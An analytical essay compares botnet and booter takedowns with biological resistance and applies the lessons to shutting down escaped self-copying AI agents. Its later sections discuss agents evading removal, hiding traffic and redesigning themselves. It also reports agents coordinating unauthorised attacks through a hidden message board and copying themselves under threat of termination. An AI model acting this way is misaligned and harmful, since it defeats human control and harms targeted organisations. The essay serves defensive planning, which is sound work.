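As with GameOver Zeus, a change to DanaBot's software gave defenders a new opportunity. In June 2022, DanaBot's programmers released a version with a bug that made its servers leak parts of their memory. Zscaler's researchers used the leak for almost three years to learn about the operators and their systems.

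### The cases side by side

These are nine takedowns of eight networks, since ZeroAccess appears twice. "Cut off" means the operators could no longer instruct the infected machines, at least for a time.

| Takedown | Share reached | Layers hit | Arrests | Infected machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker, 2009 | Most machines with older versions; nearly a million moved to version C | Web addresses only | None; author unknown | Cut off, mostly not cleaned |
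| ZeroAccess, July 2013 | About 59% of one of two networks | Peer-to-peer network | None | Cut off; clean-up left to providers |
| ZeroAccess, December 2013 | 18 fraud servers | Fraud servers only | None | Still under the operators' control |
| GameOver Zeus, 2014 | All or nearly all active machines | All layers, together | None; leader charged | Cut off; 31% fewer after a month |
| TrickBot, 2020 | 120 of 128 servers | Configuration, then servers weeks later | None at the time; two programmers in 2021 | Cut off briefly, not cleaned |
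| Emotet, 2021 | All three networks | Servers and update channel, together | Two | Cut off, then cleaned by police |
| Glupteba, 2021 | Unknown; 78% fewer infected machines later | Servers and accounts, but not the reserve channel | None; two men sued | Cut off, not cleaned by Google |
| Qakbot, 2023 | More than 700,000 machines identified | Servers and update channel, together | None; alleged leader charged in 2025 | Cleaned by the FBI |
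| DanaBot, 2025 | Not published | Servers and domains | Few; 16 people charged | Cut off; authorities notified victims |

| Takedown | Time to recovery | What had changed | Most likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker, 2009 | Weeks, for version C only | More addresses, direct updates | Directed adaptation |
| ZeroAccess, July 2013 | Operators never lost the second network | The tougher network made up more of the total | Selection between versions, one of them just upgraded |
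| ZeroAccess, December 2013 | Hours, then again after three and a half months | A less capable fraud program | The operators' choice, for unknown reasons |
| GameOver Zeus, 2014 | Six weeks, from nothing | No peer-to-peer network | Directed adaptation and reseeding |
| TrickBot, 2020 | Weeks | Signed updates | Probably directed adaptation |
| Emotet, 2021 | Almost ten months | New encryption, more commands | Reseeding, with ordinary upgrades |
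| Glupteba, 2021 | Six months | Many more hidden servers | A reserve channel built beforehand |
| Qakbot, 2023 | Three and a half months, on a small scale | Updated software; later, different methods of attack | Ordinary upgrade; the change of methods may have begun earlier |
| DanaBot, 2025 | Six months | New version using Tor | Unclear |

"Recovery" here means only that the malware was active again. The new GameOver Zeus, the later ZeroAccess and the new Qakbot were much smaller than the networks they replaced, so they don't show that the takedowns failed. These cases are also well known, and a botnet that disappeared quietly after a takedown would be less likely to get that attention. Sophos' *Banking botnets the battle continues* adds two more returns in 2015, Ramnit and Bugat.

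### Why selection was rare

Selection needs variation, and the operators kept removing it by sending every machine the same update. Such an update wipes out most differences between copies, including any that might have helped some of them survive. Bacteria have no equivalent of these centrally issued updates. Two versions existed side by side only while an update was incomplete, as with ZeroAccess in July 2013 and Conficker in March 2009. A takedown during that period can favour one version over the other, but the operators can undo the effect with their next update.

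Distinguishing directed adaptation from an upgrade that was already planned is harder. Pearce and colleagues recorded 51 new ZeroAccess modules between mid-June 2013 and late April 2014, or roughly one every six days. At that rate, a new module would be likely in the week after a takedown even if the operators had not noticed the takedown. The module released on 5 December is identifiable as a response only because it contained the addresses of replacement servers.

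Pearce and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to identify which sellers of advertising traffic relied on the ZeroAccess botnet. They found many sellers whose clicks dropped sharply in the hour of the takedown, but they also found many sharp drops when they compared two ordinary days, caused by things like exhausted advertising budgets. They had to combine the timing with other evidence, such as whether a seller's clicks came from parts of the internet where ZeroAccess was common. Nobody has applied an equally strict test to changes in botnet software, and nobody can observe how the operators of GameOver Zeus would have changed it without a takedown.

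The case for directed adaptation is strongest where several kinds of evidence support it. Conficker's new version appeared soon after the blocking began and defeated that specific method of blocking, and its author was visibly following the defenders' work. With GameOver Zeus, defenders saw the operators fix weaknesses after successive takedown attempts. The case is weaker for TrickBot, where it depends on a single feature, and weaker still for Emotet and DanaBot.

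In several cases the operators learned from publications as well as from attacks. The operators of GameOver Zeus read what researchers had written about them, and those of ZeroAccess may have fixed a weakness in their botnet after reading a conference paper. That update put half the botnet out of Symantec's reach before its operation had started. A failed or partial takedown reveals the same kind of information, which is a drawback even when it has not helped any copy survive.

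The operators could use what they learned because nearly all of them remained free. The two people police arrested over Emotet had helped run its servers, and others rebuilt the botnet. Srizbi's operators did not need to learn anything because they only had to wait for FireEye's money to run out.

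## Measurements across many takedowns and clean-ups

Several research groups have counted attacks, websites or infected machines on a large scale instead of following one botnet's history. Their counts give a fairly clear picture of how long a takedown's effect lasts, but little evidence about whether the survivors had become harder to remove.

### Police action against DDoS-for-hire sites

A DDoS-for-hire site, or booter, sells attacks that flood a website or a home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Booters don't copy themselves, but police have seized them in batches and researchers can count the attacks independently, so these takedowns are unusually well measured.

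*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used five years of data from the attack totals that booters publish to attract customers and from decoy machines that attackers try to use to bounce traffic at their victims. After police seized 15 booter domains (web addresses) in December 2018, both counts fell, then recovered within weeks. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) found a similar temporary drop in traffic at a major internet exchange and two internet providers, and one booter quickly resumed under a new domain.

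The next big operation was larger. On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 of the largest booters, about half of those then operating. In May 2023 it seized 13 more, belonging to 11 booters. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, measured the effect with two networks of decoys (Hopscotch and AmpPot), alerts from customers of the security company Netscout, and the booters' own totals. They used a regression to separate the effect of the December seizures from trends and seasonal changes. The last two columns below follow from its coefficients:

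| Attack records | Weekly attacks, before and after | Adjusted fall | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoys | 45,000 to 25,000 | 39% | 3% to 62% |
| AmpPot decoys | 80,000 to 40,000 | 43% | 13% to 63% |
| Netscout, attacks over UDP (the protocol booters most often exploit) | 100,000 to 70,000 | 16% | 4% to 26% |
| Netscout, attacks over TCP | 300,000 to 240,000 | 1% | 8% fall to 6% rise |
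| Booters' own totals | 55 million to 45 million | 13% | 5% to 20% |

The effect lasted about six weeks at most. Some of it may have been due to Christmas, because UDP attacks also fell significantly in the Hopscotch and Netscout records at Christmas 2021, when there was no comparable takedown. The May 2023 seizures had no detectable effect on the number of attacks.

Search adverts seem to have worked for longer than the seizures. Vu and colleagues describe a campaign by Britain's National Crime Agency that ran from December 2017 to June 2018, cost a few thousand pounds, and warned people in the UK that such attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks on other countries kept rising, but the effect vanished soon after the adverts stopped. The other countries served as a comparison group, which the seizures lacked because they were global.

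### Which booters came back

Of the 48 booters seized in December 2022, 25 returned, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 seized in May 2023 returned. If every booter had the same 52% chance of returning after each seizure, the chance of all 11 returning would have been less than one in a thousand. The sites seized in May therefore differed from the average site seized in December, which is unsurprising because nine of them had already returned once.

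One explanation, which Vu and colleagues raise, is that takedowns drive out only weakly committed operators. Another is that the remaining operators had prepared. In May, the nine booters seized twice typically got a new domain working one hour after registering it, compared with eight hours for the booters that returned in December. The share of seized domains registered in the United States also fell, from 88% to 69%. The numbers were too small for reliable statistical tests, and both explanations could be true.

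This is the nearest thing to selection in the booter data, but it lacks inheritance, because a determined operator who survives a seizure does not produce other determined operators. The survivors were also much weaker. Their new domains got 80% to 90% fewer visits than their old ones.

The number of attacks recovered anyway, partly because new, smaller booters opened. After the 2018 seizures, large surviving booters took over the market share of those that closed, much as in competitive release. This did not happen after December 2022. The two largest booters, which accounted for over half of self-reported attacks, escaped both rounds of seizures but grew no faster than before.

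### How slowly infected machines disappear

Botnet takedowns often leave infected machines for someone else to clean. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) measured how long that takes using Conficker, whose author had lost control of most infected machines in 2009. The study covers 62 countries and uses sinkhole records from February 2009 to September 2014.

In a typical country, the number of machines infected with Conficker peaked around the end of 2010 and then fell by 37% a year. At that rate, it takes about a year and a half to halve the number and almost ten years to remove 99%. The slowest countries managed about 23% a year and the fastest more than 50%. These are net rates, since Conficker was still infecting new machines. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years.

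Asghari and colleagues found no sign that Conficker declined faster in countries with national centres that told internet providers about infected customers and helped those customers clean their computers. Only about seven countries had such centres, so the comparison could have missed a modest effect. Some providers may also have ignored Conficker because its author could no longer use it. That would have been a mistake, because 15% of the internet addresses with GameOver Zeus infections in late 2014 also appeared in the Conficker records. The overlap was 6% when the lists were compared day by day, which reduces errors from changing addresses.

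In many countries, Conficker disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it infected, so the owners of infected machines were less likely than other people to upgrade. These owners were hard to reach, and a defender who looked only at the surviving infections might mistake this for the worm becoming harder to remove. Having a neglectful owner helped the worm survive on a machine, but its copies could not inherit that advantage.

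When some infected machines are easier to clean than others, removal usually slows as the easy ones disappear. In most countries, the number of Conficker infections fell at a nearly constant percentage rate for more than three years. This suggests the remaining machines were not becoming steadily harder to clean, although changes in the rate of new infections could have hidden such a trend.

### Getting owners to act

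In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) tested clean-up methods in a study of 220 customers whose cameras, routers or similar devices were infected with Mirai, malware that recruits such devices into botnets. The study included a randomised trial in which some customers received no notice.

The most effective method was a "walled garden", in which the internet provider restricts a customer's connection and explains how to clean the device. It removed 92% of infections within 14 days. Customers who received only an email did no better than those who received nothing.

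Between 58% and 74% of infections disappeared without any notice to customers, in the control group and in two other networks. Mirai runs only in a device's memory, so restarting the device removes it, and some owners probably did this without knowing. Without the control group, the emails would have appeared to work. The benefit of the walled garden is also smaller than 92% suggests, though still large. It left 8% of infections in place, compared with 26% to 42% where customers got no notice.

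Only 5% of the customers who had cleaned their devices had another infection in the following five months. This was surprising because, in the same researchers' laboratory tests, real devices caught Mirai again within minutes. Owners may have changed a password or stopped connecting the device to the internet. Laboratory reinfection rates for agents could also be a poor guide to reinfection on machines that people own and use.

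### How much a takedown misses

A slow clean-up matters less if the operator can't regain control of the infected computers. In *Beheading Hydras*, Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues (2013) checked how completely three takedowns had cut off the operators' domains. They used historical records to find domains that had pointed to the same servers as the seized ones, then identified those that known malware contacted or that had a bad reputation. They measured each group by how often computers looked up its domains.

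The results of takedowns varied widely. Microsoft's 2011 takedown of the Kelihos spam botnet reached nearly all the domains that known malware used. Its 2012 action against domains under 3322.org missed most such domains. Related domains with known links to malware received about 14 times as many lookups as those Microsoft redirected, so the takedown covered at most about 7% of the combined lookups. In a takedown of a botnet built with the Zeus malware, Microsoft redirected more domains than its court order listed and disrupted another organisation's sinkhole.

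These figures depend on the researchers' own methods of identifying malicious domains, since no complete list existed. Seizing everything connected to the suspect servers would have caught more, but with heavy collateral damage. In the 3322.org case, the wider group of domains received 655 times as many lookups as the redirected ones, and many of those domains were probably innocent.

The takedown of Kelihos covered most of its domains but did not stop it, because infected machines could also pass instructions directly to one another and new versions appeared soon afterwards. Nadji and colleagues also examined 45 botnets that were active in April 2013 and found that defenders could probably disable 42 of them by taking down domains alone. The other three could keep generating new domains or use a peer-to-peer network.

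Rossow and colleagues tested how well peer-to-peer botnets resisted disruption. Some were easy to disrupt, while others could use backup channels to recover from an attack that had initially succeeded. Resistance to disruption did not reliably predict how long a botnet lasted. ZeroAccess was among the longest-lived, yet its network was relatively easy to sinkhole. A population may survive for years just because nobody has seriously tried to remove it, so age alone is poor evidence of evasiveness.

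### Mozi, two years after its takedown

The newest of these measurements is of Mozi, a peer-to-peer botnet of routers, video recorders and similar devices. In late 2023, either its creators or the Chinese authorities sent out an update that replaced the malware with a harmless program. *MoZombie*, by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, still found an average of 12,501 infected devices a day in 2025, although news reports had described a complete takedown.

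Other researchers had counted around 17,000 a day in 2022. Nobody used the same method just before and just after the takedown, so we can't tell from the two figures whether Mozi barely shrank or collapsed and grew back. Either way, it was sustaining itself without an operator. The median infection lasted about ten hours, yet the total stayed roughly stable, so each infection led to about one new infection (a reproduction number close to 1).

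Mohammed and colleagues also tracked variants, which is rare in this field. They unpacked 347 samples of Mozi and sorted them into five versions. All five continued to circulate, and no new ones appeared. The malware still relied on old software flaws, the newest from 2022. Nothing suggests that Mozi had adapted to the takedown.

However, the researchers collected samples only after the 2023 update, so they cannot rule out selection. Any version better at avoiding the update would have been more common in 2025 than before the update, but there is no earlier sample for comparison.

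One version of Mozi became more common from August 2025, with no takedown to explain it. Part of the increase came from two networks in Pakistan, where the number of infected devices had risen sharply. The researchers suspect that someone had connected a batch of old, vulnerable equipment. If police had acted against Mozi that month, the same change could easily have looked like selection.

### Survivors missing from the counts

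All these studies count a proxy for the population, such as attacks, visits, domain lookups or internet addresses. Even a perfect count of copies would not show which variants they were, and real counts also tend to miss particular kinds of survivors.

Researchers often measure a peer-to-peer botnet by crawling it, which means asking each machine for the addresses of others. Rossow and colleagues compared this with placing decoys in the network and waiting for infected machines to contact them. Crawling could find as few as one in a hundred of the machines that the decoys found. Between 60% and 87% of the machines on the crawlers' lists were behind firewalls or similar barriers, so the crawlers could not contact them to check that they were real.

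Mohammed and colleagues got a better result for Mozi by combining methods. Crawling found 172,706 addresses that had not tried to infect their decoys, but a much larger set of monitored addresses received traffic from all but 6,065 (3.5%) of them. Most of the machines that seemed quiet were therefore active, and the decoys covered too little of the internet to detect them. A device that neither answered the crawler nor contacted any monitored address would be missing from every count.

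Sinkholes have a different limitation, because they record only machines that still contact the defenders. If an operator moves a machine to a new channel, the machine disappears from the sinkhole's records just as a cleaned one does. The takedown would then seem to be making progress while the operator was regaining control.

Suppose that defenders can find 90% of ordinary agents but only 10% of evasive ones. In the earlier example, a takedown reduced a population of 990 ordinary and 10 evasive copies to about 10 and 8. On average, the defenders would find nine ordinary survivors and 0.8 evasive ones. From these, they would estimate the evasive share at about 8%, when it was really about 45%, and they would miss about seven of the eight copies most likely to survive the next attempt.

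### How to test for selection

A test would need samples of variants from before and after a takedown, and a control group that the takedown did not affect. None of the studies here combined all three. Nadji and colleagues had malware samples from before a takedown, Mohammed and colleagues had samples from after one, and Çetin and colleagues had a control group but counted infected customers rather than variants.

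Defenders would begin by sampling agents in several separate networks and recording whatever an agent can pass on, such as its files, instructions and choice of model provider. They would choose at random which networks to clean first, then sample all the networks again. The different explanations for a tougher population predict different results:

| Explanation | Cleaned networks | Untouched networks |
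|---|---|---|
| Selection among existing variants | A variant from the earlier sample becomes more common | Little change |
| An upgrade already planned | A new version spreads | It spreads there too |
| Directed adaptation sent to every copy | A new version counters the takedown | It appears there too, but only after the takedown |
| Survival on neglected machines | Much the same variants, on machines that owners rarely maintain | Little change |
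| Reseeding | New arrivals match the variants at their source | Little change |

The best measure is the ratio of evasive to ordinary copies. In the example, it rises from 10/990 to 8/10, or about 80-fold. If the ratio doubled in the untouched networks over the same period, perhaps because of a planned upgrade, the takedown would account for about a 40-fold rise.

This measure can partly correct for copies that are hard to find. If defenders detect 90% of ordinary copies and 10% of evasive ones, both the earlier and the later ratio would be nine times too low, so the change between them would still be about 80-fold. The correction fails if the takedown changes how easy copies are to find. It also fails if defenders sample with the same technique they use for removal, since a copy that avoids one will then avoid the other. The measure is also unreliable when defenders can find few evasive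 copies. If 1% of the copies they can find are evasive, they need to sample about 300 to have a 95% chance of including one. In the example, they could expect to find only one evasive copy before the takedown, among nearly 900 copies.

The number of networks matters as well as the number of copies, because agents in one network often share a recent ancestor and the same conditions. If three of six networks are cleaned first, there are only 20 ways to choose the three, so even a perfect split between cleaned and untouched networks would occur by chance one time in 20. If five of ten are cleaned first, a perfect split would occur by chance one time in 252.

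A variant could become more common after a takedown without being evasive. To test for evasion, defenders could let sampled survivors copy themselves in a sealed test network and then use the same removal method on the offspring. If the offspring survived no better than ordinary agents, the parents had probably been lucky or had run on well-protected machines.

Leaving some networks untouched is the hardest part to justify, because agents there can go on doing harm and making copies. Defenders could limit this by delaying the takedown in those networks for only a few days. During the delay, however, agents in the cleaned networks could warn the others, as the Toronto worm's shared knowledge would allow, and the untouched networks would then no longer show what happens without a takedown.

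## Where the evidence conflicts and what carries over to AI agents

Nobody has run such a test on AI agents, so defenders have to plan from evidence about bacteria, insects, other animals and ordinary malware. That evidence conflicts in places, partly because the populations differed and partly because researchers defined success differently.

| Question | Mathematical models | Experiments and clinical trials | Crops and animal eradication | Worm and botnet takedowns |
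|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does partial removal leave tougher survivors? | Yes, if they inherit the difference | Yes, in bacteria and in mice with malaria | Often in insects, but not in the rats of Henderson Island | Seldom through selection, more often because operators changed the software |
| Is it better to strike hard or hold back? | Hard, if the strongest treatment also stops resistant individuals | Hard in bacteria, light in mice and in a small cancer trial | Holding back delayed resistance, but striking hard eradicated a pest | Hard |
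| Do two methods work better together than in turn? | Usually | Yes for HIV and tuberculosis, unclear for many bacterial infections | Yes, if the pest resists neither yet | Probably |
| Does timing matter? | Early removal leaves fewer chances for new variants | Small populations recovered least often | Second toxins often came too late | Delay helped botnets grow, but early attempts warned their operators |

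### Why only some survivors became tougher

Resistance followed treatment in laboratories and fields far more often than selection followed botnet takedowns. One reason is that the organisms often differed from one another before treatment began. Huijben and colleagues put resistant parasites into every mouse, and Bt crops exposed huge insect populations to the toxin when some insects already carried rare resistance genes. Most malware has no comparable variety. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich class most computer viruses as marginal examples of natural selection because they have no source of new variation. Botnet operators also erased existing differences whenever they updated every machine.

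Research methods exaggerate the contrast. Laboratory researchers often choose combinations of organisms and drugs that they expect to produce resistance, so their results probably overstate how common it is. Researchers who study takedowns usually count infected machines without sorting the malware into variants, so they could miss selection. The botnet record is therefore weak evidence about what would happen in a varied population of agents.

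Some survivors were no tougher than those that died. The Henderson rats probably never ate enough poison, and many Conficker infections lasted because nobody maintained the machines. The same method can still work on survivors like these if it reaches them.

### Why hard treatment worked in bacteria and backfired in mice

Sudden high doses wiped out most populations of bacteria, while aggressive treatment in mice helped resistant parasites multiply. The bacteria mostly had to evolve resistance during treatment, and a sudden dose left them little time. The mice already contained parasites that the drug could not control, so a high dose removed only those parasites' competitors. Day and Read's model accounts for both results.

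Much of the remaining conflict comes from different aims. Adaptive therapy and refuges succeed if a tumour or pest stays manageable for longer, while eradication succeeds only when nothing is left. Arizona's cotton growers pursued both aims in turn.

None of the botnet cases involved deliberate restraint, so they cannot show whether it would have worked. They do show the value of cutting off every channel at once, as defenders did with GameOver Zeus but not with ZeroAccess.

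### Combination, sequence and timing

In the models, using two methods at once works much better than the alternatives. Siedentop and colleagues pooled clinical trials and found no general benefit, though some of those trials compared entirely different drugs. The models assume that both methods work and that no single change defeats both. Combinations did well where those conditions roughly held, as with HIV drugs and Australian cotton, but not where only one method worked, as with South Africa's two-toxin maize.

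Defenders can also use methods in sequence if they apply the second while the surviving population is still small. The sequences used against American cotton pests and TrickBot were slower, which gave the insects time to adapt and warned TrickBot's operators.

Another drawback of switching unpredictably between methods is that it can favor lineages whose members behave differently from one another. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models a lineage whose members each take one of two actions, only one of which, chosen by chance, lets them reproduce in a given generation. A lineage whose members all take the same action dies out the first time that action fails, while a mixed lineage survives and grows fastest in the long run when its mix matches the odds. If one action works 70% of the time, the fastest-growing lineage has 70% of its members taking it, and an evenly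 split lineage grows about 8% more slowly per generation.

Defenders who switched at random between two methods could therefore favour a mixed population that neither method would eliminate. If they used both methods in every generation, an agent that could evade only one would leave no copies.

All four kinds of evidence favour acting while the population is small, but they conflict over whether to act before everything is ready. Unlike bacteria, botnet operators studied failed takedowns and read published research. Waiting also does more harm the faster the population is growing, and would do little harm if a botnet's operators had stopped expanding it.

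### What changes when the copies are software

Copies of an agent do not mate, so ordinary agents cannot dilute an evasive agent's traits, and the genetic argument for refuges fails.

Ordinary agents might still hold back evasive ones by competing with them for machines or money, but only if these are scarce. In the competition model used earlier, removing ordinary agents from half of the suitable machines doubled the rate at which evasive ones copied themselves. If ordinary agents occupied only 5% of the machines, removing them would raise that rate by about 5%, so leaving them in place would do very little to slow the evasive ones.

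Ordinary agents may even help evasive ones. Cadotte gives an example of two lineages that each decline alone but grow together, because each raises the other's rate of reproduction. Crawley and Tanaka describe a 2026 incident in which agents cooperated outside a planned experiment. The agents set up a message board inside OpenAI's systems and used it to share discoveries about security flaws and coordinate unauthorised attacks on other organisations. If evasive agents can use what ordinary ones discover, leaving the ordinary ones running could make the evasive ones more dangerous.

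Competition alone can only slow the spread of the evasive agents. Their share falls between takedowns only if evasion also puts them at a disadvantage, as resistance did to the Chinese bollworms. Hiding could well slow copying. Transferring the 119 GB of weights for Qwen3.5-122B takes about 16 minutes at a gigabit per second, but more than a day at a hundredth of that speed, which would attract less attention. The 50 KB of a text-file agent would take less than a second at either speed. An agent might also hide only while defenders were searching, and so avoid the disadvantage at other times, whereas a resistance mutation that handicaps bacteria usually does so all the time.

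Accidental changes are probably less of a threat in software than in bacteria. In one experiment in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, 43 of 60 offspring of a tiny artificial replicator were exact copies. The other 17 all had errors that stopped them from reproducing, because almost any random change breaks a program. In another experiment, some populations stopped mutating. An agent's written notes and instructions tolerate errors better, since a language model can usually understand text that contains a mistake. But if copies are identical, a method that removes one should remove any other that runs in similar conditions.

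Deliberate changes don't have to be rare or random. Lo and Zhao compare three kinds of adaptation. Darwinian evolution can take arbitrarily long if the best variant is rare at the start. If individuals can also learn and pass on what they have learned, that initial rarity no longer limits adaptation. Adaptation is faster still when agents generate several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best, provided they learn effectively enough. Trying more variants always helps in the model, but on hard problems the gain approaches a ceiling.

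Sharing also makes rescue depend much less on whether the first evasive copy survives. In the slow takedown of 10,000 agents modelled earlier, the chance of rescue was 39%, partly because an evasive copy could die out before it established itself. If that copy could immediately pass its advantage to every other agent, the chance would rise to about 63%. When half of the new copies have appeared, 5,000 agents are still running, so defenders could suddenly face thousands of evasive agents instead of one, without any selection having taken place. However, the channel agents use to share could lead defenders to them.

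### Whether AI systems undergo Darwinian evolution

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection will shape AI systems because they meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions: variation, inheritance and unequal success in spreading. As Boudry and Friederich summarise his argument, competition between companies and between countries will then favour deceptive, power-seeking AI systems.

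Boudry and Friederich reply that Lewontin's conditions are only a minimum, and that processes that meet them can be more or less Darwinian. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, which compares populations on several scales, such as how accurate copying is and how much an individual's success depends on its own traits rather than luck. AI development departs from the classic pattern because companies borrow improvements from one another, which mixes the lines of descent, and because engineers choose changes with some idea of their effects. Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to domestication. Breeders have used selection to make many dogs docile, so selection does not necessarily make AI systems selfish. They regard control over reproduction as the main difference between domesticated and feral populations.

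In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which that control erodes. They are less reassured by the comparison with domestic animals. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary by Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains that breeders have mostly selected for traits that do not affect their control over the animals. AI developers select for intelligence, which could help a system escape control. Boudry answers in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control.

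The two sides largely agree about agents that already copy themselves outside human control. Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks' warning for AI systems that "go feral" and compete in a truly Darwinian way. They add that intelligent agents might plan their own evolution, in which case it would not be blind. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry say that the self-copying seen so far makes uncontrolled evolution possible, although it did not itself result from evolution.

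A takedown combines features of breeding and natural selection. Defenders choose which agents to remove, but they do not control which survivors reproduce or what the offspring inherit, so they can select for evasion without intending to.

Whether selection makes AI systems selfish matters less for a takedown than in the wider debate. Boudry thinks a desire for dominance would have to come from programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. But a single uneven removal can raise the share of evasive agents, as in the earlier example where it rose from 1% to 45%, even if the agents have no desire to survive.

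Escaped agents might also keep some traits that people gave them. One reader of Boudry's essay pointed out that feral dogs still behave much like domestic ones. If developers had trained a model to accept shutdown, its copies would all have the same weights, so selection among them could not easily remove that training. But selection could still favour agents running on a different model, or copies whose instructions overrode the training.

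### The case for removing every copy

The strongest argument for full eradication starts from the warning by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research that any imperfect control over AI reproduction will favour traits that help systems escape it. Müller and colleagues therefore want human control to be "absolute and complete". They are mainly concerned with prevention, but the same reasoning applies to agents that have already escaped. Complete removal leaves no survivor that could be more evasive, learn from the attempt or restart the population.

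People have eradicated rats from hundreds of islands. Doing the same to a widespread population is much harder, and smallpox is the only human disease people have eradicated.

If complete removal is impossible, however, the warning about imperfect control also applies to an attempt at it. The argument for trying anyway is that few agents would survive, even if most of the survivors were evasive, and that defenders could keep searching for them.

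### The case for long-term suppression

Boudry agrees that attempts to eliminate feral AI agents would favour those best at avoiding removal, and concludes that eliminating them completely would probably be very hard. He expects a lasting arms race. Computer viruses and defenders have been in one for decades without a truly catastrophic outcome, because defenders update their protection long before a new virus reaches every computer. In *What Does AI Want?*, he adds that arms races rarely end in permanent victory and that parasites almost never kill off their host populations. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

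Under this approach, defenders remove every agent they find but don't count on finding the last one. Unlike containment, this approach does not depend on competition between agents, because defenders don't deliberately leave any running. It is also the only realistic aim when new copies keep arriving from a source that defenders cannot close.

The comparison with computer viruses and parasites has limits. Boudry notes that some viruses alter their own code, but they don't work out why an attack failed and redesign themselves, as an AI agent might. Malware can do enormous damage without causing a catastrophe, as NotPetya did. Parasites depend on their hosts, so a parasite that killed its only host species would die out too. An agent needs computers and electricity, but it could ruin a hospital or a company and keep running elsewhere.

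### The case that directed adaptation matters more than selection

In the takedown histories, deliberate redesign explained more of the changes than selection did. AI agents could redesign themselves without an operator, and the Toronto worm already rewrote its code after failed attacks. If deliberate redesign is the main danger, defenders should worry more about what agents can learn from a takedown than about which copies survive it. Even a takedown that removed ordinary and evasive agents at the same rate would make the next one harder if the survivors worked out how defenders had found the others.

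Redesign can also go wrong. In Lo and Zhao's model, when agents judge their variants against the wrong target, trying more variants leads them to the wrong behaviour faster, even as their measured performance improves. Surviving agents could easily make this mistake, because a removed copy may have no chance to report what happened to it. If defenders traced agents through their payments but the survivors blamed network traffic, the survivors would work on hiding their traffic and remain just as easy to trace by payment.

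Selection requires no such diagnosis. In the model, it depends on which individuals actually reproduce, so it can eventually correct a population that has adapted in the wrong direction, though perhaps slowly. Directed adaptation is therefore likely to matter most when agents know why copies disappeared, while selection is likely to matter most when they don't.

### Facts that would decide between these views

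Whether defenders should aim for eradication or suppression depends mainly on how many of the agents they can reach. Eradication is realistic if every copy needs something that defenders can cut off, or if defenders can find nearly all the copies and close every source of new ones. If many agents run where nobody can remove them, defenders may only be able to suppress them. The harm a single agent can do also matters, because suppression is a poor outcome if even a few survivors could cause a disaster.

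The speed of a change can help distinguish selection from directed adaptation. Evasive agents need between six and seven doublings to increase from 10 to 1,000 by reproduction alone. If agents normally take days to double but the number of evasive agents grows this much within an hour, existing copies must have received the change from other agents or an operator. A slow increase is harder to interpret, since agents can also redesign themselves gradually.

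Tests run before any agent escapes could provide some of this information. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes a test in which an automated process repeatedly scales down services that an agent has to keep running. Such a test can show whether the threat of termination leads an agent to copy itself. To study evasion, researchers would also need to track the copies through repeated removals and compare the ones that survive with the ones removed.

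*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) calls for measurable thresholds to identify when an AI deployment has become able to evolve, and for assessing the whole system around a model as well as the model itself. This matters for text-file agents because two of them can use the same model but pass on different instructions.

Containment would require the most favourable combination of conditions. Agents would have to be short of machines or money, evasion would have to keep putting the agents that use it at a disadvantage, evasive agents would have to gain little from ordinary ones, and the agents left running would have to be nearly harmless.

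## How a shutdown campaign could be designed

In August 2026 defenders took down Sality, a peer-to-peer botnet active since at least 2003, following most of the steps the evidence supports. *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* (Martin, 2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike studied the malware extensively before it and its partners cut more than 15,000 infected computers off from the operators. According to *23-Year-Old Sality P2P Botnet Disrupted* (Arghire, 2026), they manipulated the lists that infected machines used to find one another and took down the web addresses that supplied new malicious programs. CircleID's *International Operation Disrupts Sality Botnet After More Than Two Decades* notes that the longer task of finding and cleaning the machines came afterwards. Emotet took almost ten months to return, so it is too early to tell whether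 Sality will.

A campaign against AI agents could follow a similar order, but defenders would have to pay more attention to how copies differ and what the survivors might learn.

### Mapping the population

Before removing any copies, defenders need to know where the copies run, what they depend on and how they differ. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) warns that tracing a rogue AI system to its hardware could be very difficult or effectively impossible. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) points out that the sites that could host a model are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those needed to train one, because running a model takes far less computing power.

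Defenders can estimate how many copies they have missed by running two searches that use different techniques. Suppose the first finds 6,000 copies, the second finds 5,000, and 3,000 appear in both. The first search found 60% of the copies that the second did, so if the two are independent, it probably found about 60% of all copies. That puts the total at about 10,000. Defenders have found 8,000 of these, so they have missed about 2,000. Copies that evade one search often evade the other too, which makes this estimate too low.

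Defenders should also capture copies from several networks, record what each can pass on, and try every removal method on them in a sealed test network. The results give defenders the baseline that South African experts lacked for Bt maize. Defenders should keep this work secret, because botnet operators have learned from published research.

Mapping takes time, and its results go out of date. If copies double every five days, there will be four times as many at the end of a ten-day survey as at the start, and three-quarters of them will have appeared since it began.

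### Closing the source

The reseeding calculation showed that even perfect removal cannot empty a network while new copies keep arriving. The source might be a person with the original files, a company whose own agents are still spreading, or a library of skills from which agents keep relearning harmful code. It may also be a different population, as when TrickBot reinstalled Emotet.

An organisation can be a source without knowing it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that persist as a "shadow population" after an organisation believes it has shut them down. Every organisation that has run the agent should therefore check its own systems, including those it thinks it has cleaned.

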